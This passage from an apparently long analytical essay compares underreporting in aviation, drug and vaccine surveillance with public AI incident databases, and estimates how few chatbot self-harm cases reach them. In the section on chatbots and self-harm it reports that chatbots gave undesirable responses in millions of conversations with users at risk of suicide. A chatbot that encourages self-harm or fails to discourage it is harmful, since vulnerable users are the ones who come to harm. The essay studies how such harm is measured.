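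Accascina reported the mistake to NASA, which runs the reporting system and has no power to punish pilots. NASA protected his identity, and because he filed promptly, he received limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. NASA keeps the individual reports confidential but makes a database and a bulletin of lessons available to every pilot.

The offer addresses several reasons for silence. The pilot has less to fear from the regulator, the recipient has no commercial interest in the outcome, and the bulletin shows that someone reads the reports. A reader's comment under the article points out that it also helps that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without anyone's report, so a pilot who stays silent may be caught anyway. Immunity is worth less to someone whose mistakes nobody else can see, which is one objection to the safe harbours that some people propose for AI developers.

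One pilot's account isn't enough to tell how much the protection raises reporting. The immunity probably also affects which events pilots report, because it gives a pilot who has broken a rule a reason to file that a pilot who merely noticed a confusing runway sign doesn't have. The number of reports of each kind is therefore not a reliable measure of how often each problem occurs.

### The growth in reports of wildlife strikes

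The FAA's wildlife strike database has one of the longest records of an effort to raise voluntary reporting. *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1* (Dolbeer, 2009) cites two early estimates of the share of strikes that were reported, based on a few airlines' and airports' own records. Most of these records were from the 1990s, and about 20% of the strikes in them had been reported to the FAA.

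Dolbeer estimated that 39% of wildlife strikes at airports certificated by the FAA for passenger airlines were reported from 2004 to 2008. He assumed that the strike rates reported at 27 airports, many with well-established wildlife programmes, were the true rates everywhere. The 39% is too low if those airports set up programmes because they had more birds than others, and too high if they missed some strikes themselves.

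FAA gives Dolbeer's later estimate of the reporting rate for 2009 to 2013, which is 91% for commercial aircraft at certificated airports and 93% for strikes that caused damage. The estimates of 20%, 39% and 91% cover different sets of strikes, so the apparent rise over about fifteen years is doubtful, especially the last step. If the number of strikes had stayed the same, an increase from 39% to 91% should have multiplied the number of reports by 2.3. Reports to FAA rose by only about half, from over 7,500 a year at the time of Dolbeer's 2009 study to 11,399 in 2013. Either the actual number of strikes fell by about a third, or much of the apparent improvement comes from the change in method and in the aircraft covered.

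Reporting of bird strikes has grown a great deal since 1990, and the FAA has made it easier. People can file on a website or a phone, and airlines and airports can send reports directly from their own software. The Smithsonian Institution identifies the species from feathers and other remains, so airports learn which birds to keep away. Since 2012, air traffic control staff have had to report any bird strike they learn of, and since 2014 the FAA has given awards to airports with good reporting programmes. In 2009, an airliner was forced to land in the Hudson River after geese entered both engines, which also drew attention to the danger. Many of these changes overlapped, so the figures can't show how much each one contributed.

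Much of the reporting of bird strikes no longer depends on pilots. Airport operations staff filed 63% of the reports in 2024, including reports of carcasses they had found, while pilots filed 18%. Looking for dead birds on a runway is close to active surveillance, and it can find strikes that the pilot never felt.

In 2009, Dolbeer thought that a 39% reporting rate was enough to follow national trends, and he did not recommend compulsory reporting. He thought the problem was a lack of reports from particular airports and airlines. Those airports needed fuller records of their own strikes to decide which species to control.

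### How better reporting can look like more harm

A successful reporting campaign raises the number of reported incidents whether or not harm increases. If the reported share triples while the number of harmful events falls by a third, the number of reports doubles. Publicity can have the same effect, as it probably did after the warning letter about cerivastatin.

According to AINonline (2015), reported wildlife strikes on aircraft rose from 1,851 in 1990 to 11,399 in 2013, while strikes that damaged an aircraft peaked at 764 in 2000 and then fell by 21% to 605. Anyone who looked only at the total would have thought that the danger was still growing after 2000. These figures are counts rather than rates, so some of the fall in damaging strikes may be due to changes in the number of flights.

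The FAA also adjusts for traffic. At certificated airports, reported strikes rose from 12.70 per 100,000 take-offs and landings in 2000 to 41.29 in 2024, while damaging strikes barely changed, from 1.40 to 1.46. By this measure harm was flat rather than falling, but a regulator who relied on the overall rate would have concluded that harm had more than tripled.

The percentage of reports that mention damage can mislead in the other direction. Across all US reports, it fell from 18% in 1995 to 4% in 2024, probably because people now report many more harmless collisions rather than because collisions have become much less dangerous.

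A count of severe events is more reliable if people were already reporting nearly all of them, because a campaign to increase reporting can then add few more reports. This is less likely to be true at general aviation airports, which mainly serve private aircraft and where people report a smaller share of strikes. Damaging strikes there rose by 77% between 2000 and 2024, from 0.26 to 0.46 per 100,000 take-offs and landings. Better reporting could explain some of this increase, but the increase was in strikes above 1,500 feet, with no significant rise closer to the ground. If pilots had simply become more willing to report damage, reports of damage at low altitude should have risen too, so at least part of the increase is probably real.

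## When have incomplete reports been enough to act on?

Regulators have often withdrawn drugs because of a few reports, without knowing how many cases they had missed. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, examined withdrawals between 1953 and 2013 and found that the evidence in 72% of cases consisted of anecdotal reports. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* covers 95 products that regulators or companies withdrew at least partly because of deaths, and only eight of those decisions relied on randomized comparisons.

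These figures show how regulators behave, but they don't measure how often regulators are right, because they leave out harmful drugs that never attracted convincing reports and some of the withdrawn drugs may have been harmless. *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* found that 35 of 47 anecdotal reports were clearly correct, but 28 of those 35 had good support from the start. Later evidence confirmed only 7 of the other 19 reports. The paper recommends that agencies look for features that make a first report more credible, such as a reaction that returns when the patient takes the drug again, or a very rare event that happens repeatedly.

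### Why a few reports can be enough

The best argument for passive surveillance is that underreporting can only make harm look smaller than it is. Suppose 5 users of a new product would suffer some event by chance, and the regulator has 20 confirmed reports of it. Then at least 20 events have happened, whatever share was reported. If only 10% were reported, the true number is 200 and the danger is much greater, but the regulator already had reason to investigate.

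To make this comparison, a regulator needs to know how many events to expect by chance:

expected events = people exposed × background rate × length of the period after exposure

A handful of reports can exceed the expected number of cases if the background rate is very low. But most cases go unreported, so when the background rate is high, reports may fall far short of the expected number even if the product has doubled the risk.

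### The rotavirus vaccine

The FDA licensed RotaShield, the first US vaccine against rotavirus, on 31 August 1998. In trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants developed intussusception. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the manufacturer listed the condition on the label and officials watched for it in VAERS.

According to *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004), VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield between mid-December 1998 and early June 1999, compared with four after other vaccines in the previous eight years. By 7 July, the number of reports after RotaShield had risen to 15.

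The 15 reports were not alarming in themselves. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimated that clinics had given 1.5 million doses by June, and that 14 to 16 infants would have developed intussusception by chance in the week after a dose. VAERS had 11 such cases. Iskander and colleagues describe the 15 reports as more than expected after allowing for underreporting. Their claim depends on that allowance, because the 11 cases point to an excess only if VAERS had received less than about three quarters of all such cases.

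The timing was more suspicious. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill between 3 and 7 days after a dose, and only one in the following week. If the vaccine had played no part, the two weeks should have had similar numbers of cases. Some of this clustering could reflect reporting habits, since doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine given a few days ago than one given two weeks ago. But none of the infants fell ill in the first two days, when doctors would have been at least as likely to suspect the vaccine.

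CDC also had early results from two places that were looking for cases systematically. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among unvaccinated infants, but the higher figure came from a single case. In Minnesota, the rate was 292, based on three cases. Neither study was large enough to show a statistically significant difference.

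On 16 July, CDC nevertheless recommended postponing vaccination. It expected more data within months, and the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so a delay would do little harm.

Two larger studies then confirmed the signal. A case-control study in 19 states found that intussusception was 37 times as likely 3 to 7 days after the first dose as in unvaccinated infants. A study of 463,277 children in managed care organizations found a 30-fold increase. Across the two studies, the 95% intervals ran from about 9 to 110, so the increase was clear even though its size was uncertain. According to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, the agency's advisory committee voted on 22 October 1999 to stop recommending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that month.

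Reports could come only after infants had been harmed. The studies estimated the extra risk at 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 11,000 vaccinated infants. Each infant received at most three doses, so 1.5 million doses must have gone to at least 500,000 infants. Even at the lower risk, the vaccine had probably caused at least 45 cases by the time CDC acted.

### The Janssen COVID-19 vaccine

On 13 April 2021, US regulators acted on just six cases. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, recommended that doctors pause use of the vaccine, of which Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses. The patients were women aged 18 to 48 who had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain 6 to 13 days after vaccination. They also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form, which made their cases easy to tell apart from those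 of people with ordinary clots.

Underreporting mattered little to this decision. If only a quarter of cases had been reported, the true number would have been 24, still fewer than 4 per million doses. A warning was also useful before anyone had proved the cause, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

Regulators had seen the pattern before. *Cerebral venous thrombosis after COVID-19 vaccination* (Gürtler, Seitz and Schramm, 2021) notes that safety monitoring had already found clots with low platelets after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which also uses a modified adenovirus.

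The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April and added a warning. CDC later reviewed medical records and confirmed 54 cases up to the end of August, or about 4 per million Janssen doses. It confirmed only three after the mRNA vaccines, which far more Americans had received. Those cases also came from VAERS, so differences in reporting could have affected the comparison, but they are very unlikely to explain a more than 400-fold difference in rates. Laboratory tests provided separate evidence. *Ad26.COV2.S Vaccine-Induced Thrombocytopenia Leading to Dural Sinus Thrombosis and Intracranial Hemorrhage* describes a patient outside the United States who tested positive for antibodies against a protein that platelets release, and whose blood activated platelets in another test.

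Guillain-Barré syndrome was the second signal. By July 2021, FDA had about 100 preliminary reports of the syndrome after roughly 12.5 million Janssen doses, and it added a warning on 12 July. At a background rate of 1 to 2 cases per 100,000 people a year, about 14 to 29 of the people vaccinated would have developed the syndrome by chance within six weeks of their dose. Even if half of the reports were wrong, the remaining 50 or so would be more than chance could explain.

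Researchers using the Vaccine Safety Datalink confirmed the increase, with 11 confirmed cases after 467,126 Janssen doses. In the first three weeks after vaccination, the rate was 34.6 per 100,000 person-years, compared with 1.4 after mRNA vaccines. After adjustment for age, sex and other differences, the risk was about 21 times as high (95% interval 7 to 65), which meant 15.5 extra cases per million people vaccinated.

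But the Datalink might not have detected the problem without VAERS. Its main weekly test compared people in the first weeks after vaccination with people vaccinated somewhat earlier. By mid-November the test still hadn't reached the threshold for a signal, because too few people in the Datalink had received the Janssen vaccine. VAERS covered about 27 times as many doses by July, which more than made up for the cases that went unreported.

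### Rofecoxib

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. Reports could not show whether it caused heart attacks, because many of its users were older people with arthritis, who often have heart attacks anyway. A doctor treating such a patient after a heart attack would probably have suspected age, smoking or high blood pressure before a painkiller, and had no test that could identify the drug as the cause.

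Even trained investigators can't reliably judge individual cases of this kind. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* cites a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators who didn't know which patients had received the drug attributed five deaths to the treatment. Three of those patients had been taking a placebo.

Randomized trials established that the painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of clotting events such as heart attacks and strokes. In the VIGOR trial, published in 2000, about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. Heart attacks were more common with rofecoxib, but the trial had no placebo group, and Merck, the drug's maker, argued that naproxen might have protected the heart. The APPROVe trial then compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps. Forty-six people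 on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 on placebo. The yearly rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 people. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

At those rates, a count of reports could have revealed little. If a million people took rofecoxib for a year, 15,000 would have such an event, including 7,800 who would have had one without the drug. If doctors reported 1% of the events, the regulator would receive 150 reports. A harmless drug would also produce about 150 reports if doctors reported 1.9% of the 7,800 events. To distinguish the harmful drug from the harmless one, the regulator would have to know the reported share to within a factor of two, and estimates of that share for the same muscle condition varied by more than that between statins.

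Yet rofecoxib's harm was much more common than the Janssen vaccine's. In this example, rofecoxib causes 7,200 extra events per million people a year, compared with 15.5 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million people vaccinated. Typical rofecoxib users may have faced a different risk from people in the trial, but the gap is large enough for the comparison to hold. Passive surveillance can detect a very rare harm and still miss one that affects hundreds of times as many people.

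### Comparing one product's reports with others

A regulator that doesn't know how many people used a product can still compare its reports with those for other products. Disproportionality analysis asks whether an event forms a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. A simple measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed using British drug reports. Here is an invented example:

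| | Reports of this event | Reports of other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| Other products | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The event makes up 6% of the reports for product A and 1% of those for other products:

PRR = (12 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 10,000) = 6

Evans and colleagues treated a drug-event pair as a signal if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 roughly matches the usual 5% significance level. In the example, chi-squared is about 45. The three-case minimum guards against ratios that depend on one or two reports. If product A had only 20 reports and one mentioned the event, its PRR would still be 5.

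Most signals that meet these thresholds are not new dangers. Evans and colleagues tested the thresholds on 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably due to the patient's underlying disease, and 17%, or about 82, needed further evaluation.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also discards most of the potential signals it examines. Its staff reviewed 1,201 in 2025, from its report database and other sources, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The EU's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 of which EMA had validated. The report database supplied some of the evidence for about 85% of the 60, so reports remain important even after this filtering.

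### Which kinds of underreporting cancel out

The PRR can stay accurate despite severe underreporting, as long as the underreporting affects all events equally. van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, worked out when the same is true of a closely related measure, the reporting odds ratio. In the example above, the odds ratio is (12 × 9,900) ÷ (188 × 100), or 6.3.

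The next table supposes that those reports are 10% of all the events that happened, then changes who reports what.

| Share of events reported | A: this event | A: other events | Others: this event | Others: other events | PRR | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of everything | 120 | 1,880 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 10% of everything | 12 | 188 | 100 | 9,900 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 10%, but 30% for all events with A | 36 | 564 | 100 | 9,900 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
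| 10%, but 30% for this event with any product | 36 | 188 | 300 | 9,900 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| 10%, but 30% for this event with A | 36 | 188 | 100 | 9,900 | 16.1 | 19.0 |
| 10%, but 2.5% for this event with A | 3 | 188 | 100 | 9,900 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The odds ratio stays the same when people report more about a product or an event in general, because the extra factor cancels out. The PRR shifts slightly when they report more about an event. Neither measure can correct for people being unusually likely or unlikely to report a particular event after a particular product. In the last row, a real sixfold excess falls below the threshold of 2.

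Even uniform underreporting can leave too few reports to meet the three-case minimum. If people reported 1% of everything, the ratio would still be about 6 on average, but the regulator would have only about one report of the event with product A.

Selective reporting has ordinary causes. Van der Heijden and colleagues give the example of hair loss, which doctors rarely report after chemotherapy because patients expect it and need the drugs. Doctors report it more readily after terbinafine, which people often take for a fungal nail infection. Publicity can also make reporting selective. The rise in reporting after the cerivastatin warning letter was large enough to push a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) from 1 to above 2 with no change in harm.

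A large ratio is more convincing, though it isn't proof. Van der Heijden and colleagues found an odds ratio of 10.8 for severe allergic reactions to the painkiller diclofenac, and thought it unlikely that selective reporting explained all of it. But *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger false signal in the World Health Organization's database. Up to 1998, the database held one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. After a fraudulent paper claimed a link, there were 42 reports in 1999, against an expected 0.4.

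Heavy reporting of one product can also hide a problem with another. Statins account for 43% of the database's reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, so reports of the condition for other drugs look normal by comparison. Fusaroli and colleagues found that a signal for the antidepressant venlafaxine became visible only in 2010, but when they removed the statin reports, it appeared in 2003.

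The comparison also fails when a product's users are already at higher risk, as with rofecoxib. For example, people take insulin for diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Insulin and stroke appear to be associated because they are reported together 167 times, where the calculation predicts 114. Among reports that list diabetes, however, there were 81 cases where the calculation predicts 166. Fusaroli and colleagues conclude that disproportionality analysis has a "supportive rather than decisive" role.

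### When a few reports are likely to suffice

Incomplete reports are most useful when the event has a low background rate, because the exact share of cases reported is then unimportant. Iskander and colleagues attribute the rotavirus finding to the event being unusual, occurring soon after vaccination, and affecting about one infant in 10,000. They consider it much harder to link a vaccine to conditions that develop slowly or affect only a small group of people.

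The event also has to be recognisable to the person who reports it and to the investigator who checks the report. X-rays or scans confirmed intussusception in all of the first 15 infants, but the Datalink's reviewers confirmed only 11 of the 21 possible cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after the Janssen vaccine. If a regulator can't check its reports, false reports may offset the missing ones, and a count above the expected number no longer proves an excess.

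Without knowing exposure, a regulator can't work out the expected number. CDC could for RotaShield because the manufacturer knew how many doses it had distributed and could estimate how many of them clinics had given. Disproportionality analysis only partly replaces this information. If a product doubled every kind of harm, each event would still make up the same share of the product's reports, so every PRR would stay the same.

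Finally, a second source of data has to be available soon enough to confirm the signal. CDC could get figures from Kaiser Permanente within weeks because FDA had required a safety study there when it licensed RotaShield, before anyone had reported a case to VAERS.

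## How much AI harm reaches public incident databases?

For most kinds of AI harm, regulators don't know how many people are exposed and have no second source of data to confirm a pattern seen in incident reports. The most complete public records of AI incidents are databases that draw mainly on the news, so an incident usually enters them only if a journalist covers it.

### How the two main databases collect cases

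The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, which covers alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. Anyone can submit a case, and editors decide which submissions qualify and which concern the same event. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, count 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors sent 84%. Most contributors come across a news story and send it in, though some search for cases or set up keyword alerts. The database held 1,460 incidents in about May 2026. By mid-November its incident numbering had reached 1828, so the total is probably now around 1,800.

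The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, automates the same job. Its monitor gets data from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the events into incidents (an AI system led to harm), hazards (an AI system plausibly could lead to harm) and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. In early December 2026, it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined.

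Some of the hazards are only remotely connected to harm. Six of the nine entries dated 2 December at the top of the list were hazards. One was a warning from Elon Musk that AI could cause human extinction, and another was a talk in which the Greek prime minister told students about deepfakes.

The number of incidents counted can depend heavily on the choice of database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the same three databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. About two thirds of these were only in the OECD monitor, even after the researchers removed hazards and other events without harm. The total may include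 some duplicates, because the researchers kept records separate when they were unsure whether they described the same incident. But the databases with human editors evidently miss many incidents that have already been in the news.

### Six stages at which incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages an incident has to pass through to reach a public database. Someone must notice the harm (detection) and recognize that an AI system was involved (attribution). A record has to exist and survive (recording), and then reach someone who reports it (disclosure). The database has to pick up the report (capture), and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

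They don't estimate how many incidents are lost at each stage, but an invented example shows how moderate losses can distort a comparison between two kinds of harm. Suppose robotaxis cause 10,000 crashes and credit-scoring software causes 10,000 unfair refusals, and each stage lets through 70% of the remaining crashes and 50% of the remaining refusals.

| After this stage | Crashes left | Unfair refusals left |
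|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Attribution | 4,900 | 2,500 |
| Recording | 3,430 | 1,250 |
| Disclosure | 2,401 | 625 |
| Capture | 1,681 | 313 |
| Scope | 1,176 | 156 |

The database contains 12% of the crashes and less than 2% of the refusals. Anyone comparing the two counts would think crashes were more than seven times as common, even though the true numbers are equal.

The difference between the two harms is realistic in direction, though perhaps not in size. A crash is sudden and visible, and it is clear that a computer was driving. Someone who is refused a loan sees only their own refusal and may not know that software treats their whole postcode the same way. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include mostly dramatic, clearly AI-related harm to English-speaking people who can make themselves heard, and to miss slow, diffuse harm to poor or remote communities.

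Linking a harm to an AI system can take years. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. One concerns a patient who had a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023, allegedly in part because of an AI-enabled navigation system. A stroke during an operation has other possible causes, and a surgeon might never suspect the software. Another entry concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, in which police allegedly relied on a facial recognition lead. The database added it about five years after the arrest.

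Companies rarely help make incidents public. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the companies had reported 33 (1.7%) in those filings. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so most of these omissions were probably legal. In 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database began recording official responses from the companies involved. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found responses for only 5.8% of the incidents added since then.

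Which incidents get recorded depends on a small number of people. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024. These four most often cited British and American news outlets, led by the Guardian.

A database can miss many incidents at this stage, as happened with Kosovo. Atherton, who compiles the roundups, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's 2026 election, then worked backwards through local coverage to find earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. Several of those incidents happened in 2025, and local media had reported them, but they were not in the database until Atherton searched for them. A similar search in another small country might well find as many.

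The last stage removes harm that isn't an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions that the AI Incident Database could not accept as incidents because its definition requires a specific harm or near harm. A known flaw that has not yet hurt anyone is classed as an "issue". The database's editors advise users to treat it as representative of "public incidents", not of all incidents.

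### Chatbots and self-harm

Incident databases mostly miss cases where a chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many conversations about suicide or self-harm between US users and chatbots included such a response.

No source gives that number, so they built it up from figures that OpenAI and others had published:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States.
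2. ChatGPT accounted for roughly 60% to 75% of web traffic to the main AI services. Scaling up to include its competitors gives 34 million weekly US chatbot users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all chatbots gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
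4. OpenAI also published test results for successive models. From these, the researchers assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

Multiplying the monthly figures and adding up the results gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The researchers then searched both databases for matching incidents. They used a language model for the AI Incident Database, and a language model, filters and human checks for the OECD monitor.

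| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations where the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |

The 12 cases in the AI Incident Database and the estimated 4 million bad responses count different things, so their ratio, three in a million, is not the share of cases that get reported. The database mostly records deaths, injuries and lawsuits, while the estimate counts bad responses whether or not anything happened afterwards. Most people who received such a response presumably did not go on to hurt themselves. Others did so after thousands of messages over many weeks, so one death could correspond to dozens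 of the conversations in the estimate. Calculating the share of harm that gets reported would require knowing how many people came to harm after such conversations, and nobody knows that number.

Of the 12 entries, six concern individual people, three are safety tests in which researchers provoked a bad response, and three are broad accounts that each cover many cases. One of the broad accounts is based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The language model estimated that the 12 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, almost all from two of the broad accounts. Dividing the higher figure by 4 million gives 2.8%, about nine thousand times the share from counting entries, and neither result is meaningful.

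The count for 2025 has also continued to grow. A man in California attempted suicide in March 2025 after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his delusions, but the incident was not added to the database until the summer of 2026.

### How solid the estimate is

The 4 million figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. It may be too high because OpenAI's test results come from what it called "challenging" conversations about self-harm, and a chatbot probably does better in ordinary ones. It may also be too low because the 0.15% counts only users who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, not those who mentioned self-harm in vaguer terms. The 0.15% also counts users rather than conversations, and some users had several such conversations in a week, although a conversation that lasted several weeks could be counted more than once.

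Another weak point is the assumption that OpenAI's figures hold for every chatbot. Google had published no comparable data for Gemini, the second most popular service. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented personas, is popular with teenagers, and most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers. ChatGPT's share of users also fell over the period, so the assumption matters more for 2025 than for 2024.

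On these figures, exposure tripled while the number of harmful conversations rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, so harm per exposed conversation fell by a little under half. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that chatbots became safer per use while total harm grew.

The fall in harm per conversation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives back an average of those shares. If OpenAI's models improved less in real use than in tests, or if competitors' models improved more slowly, the fall would be smaller or could disappear. The finding that total harm rose could also be wrong if the share of bad responses fell fast enough to offset the growth in users.

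They acknowledge considerable uncertainty. Their model allows for errors of up to a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in exposure, and gives a 59% weight to "mitigating", 10% to "escalating", in which harm per conversation also rises, and 32% to no classification. These weights assume that the errors in harm and exposure are independent, but a mistake in the number of users would affect both in the same direction.

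Even a rough estimate like this is often impossible. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify four other examples and succeeded only with self-driving cars, for which companies must report crashes. They could not classify cyberattacks on large financial firms, deepfake investment scams, or wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, because they lacked adequate figures for harm, exposure or both.

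### What news attention does to the counts

The self-harm figures also show that a news-based count can badly misrepresent a trend. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from 8 to 77 in a year, but most of the increase was in news coverage. After removing duplicates and general articles, the researchers were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

Part of the reason is technical. The monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, but newspapers cover a suicide again when the family sues, when the company responds and when the case settles, and each time can create a new entry. A database can therefore miss most cases of a harm and still count a few famous ones many times. Mengesha and colleagues argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound. That seems right for total harm,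 but the 77 entries do not give a minimum number of victims.

Comparing AI incidents with other AI news doesn't solve the problem. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices, even if the amount of harm stayed the same. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some is growing relative to the rest, while coverage of others is intermittent or declining. Coverage of a theme could decline because there is less harm or because that kind of harm has become too ordinary to be news.

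Entries in the AI Incident Database also depend on how its editors spend their time. The database added 148 entries for May to July 2025 and about 210 more by mid-November, while Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for November 2025 to January 2026 lists 108. Atherton warns against treating clusters of entries as measures of how often harm occurs, since they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. Read that way, the Kosovo entries would look like a sudden wave of political deepfakes.

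Comparing one year with another cancels out any bias that stays the same, so Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals. But journalists' interest in AI and the effort that goes into the databases have both changed. The self-harm estimate therefore uses figures on chatbot use for the trend and incident counts only as a minimum.

### Why comparing the databases would not reveal the total

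Capture-recapture would give a misleading estimate of how many AI incidents are missing from the two available lists, because both lists come mainly from the news.

Suppose there are 10,000 harmful incidents and newspapers cover 1,000. One database picks up half of the covered incidents, and the other independently picks up 30%. The lists then contain 500 and 300 incidents, with 150 on both, so the formula estimates a total of 1,000. The first database would seem to hold 50% of all incidents when it holds 5%. The calculation correctly estimates the number of incidents in the news but contains no information about the other 9,000.

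In practice the estimate would probably be even lower, because a widely reported crash is likely to enter both databases, while one that gets only a paragraph in a local paper may enter neither.

Adding AIAAIC as a third list wouldn't help much, since it also relies on public reports. The second list would have to come from a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as a random sample of chatbot conversations or hospital records.

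### Reports on AI-enabled medical devices

Medicine is one of the few areas where reports of AI failures can reach a public database without first appearing in the news. The FDA had authorized 950 devices with AI or machine learning functions by August 2024, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, and reports about them go into the agency's MAUDE database alongside reports about other devices.

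*From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites an analysis of 266 reports involving devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described harm to a patient, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% described near misses, so at least 71% described none of these. The review also cites a 2026 study in which 43 of 903 authorized AI-enabled devices (4.8%) had been recalled.

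Like other figures from MAUDE, these percentages can't show how often the devices hurt patients. The review concludes that no study has estimated AI-related harm in healthcare based on a known amount of use.

Finding the relevant reports is difficult. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* searched MAUDE for the names of manufacturers and devices, then sorted the results into 27 categories of device problem, one of which covers software. This kind of search also finds reports of problems the AI did not cause, such as a broken cable on a scanner with an AI function.

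The opposite error may be more serious. Suppose software that reads X-rays misses a tumour, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient is diagnosed a year later, when the cancer has spread. If anyone investigates, they will probably look at the radiologist's judgment, and they may not know which version of the software was running. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had had software updates. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but nothing on the X-ray screen shows that the software has missed something. GAO's finding that FDA heard of less than 1% of device problems in the 1980s concerned failures that hospital staff had at least noticed.

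### Whether anyone has measured the reported share

Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI incidents is reported, either overall or for any particular kind of harm. Mengesha and colleagues write that the databases capture "only a fraction of all AI harms", but they don't estimate the fraction.

The nearest available reporting rate is for fraud. US surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles complaints about businesses. In 2025, the FBI received about 4,400 complaints about investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. If 4.8% of victims had complained, there would have been about 92,000 victims. The AI Incident Database had 21 entries for deepfake investment scams against Americans that year.

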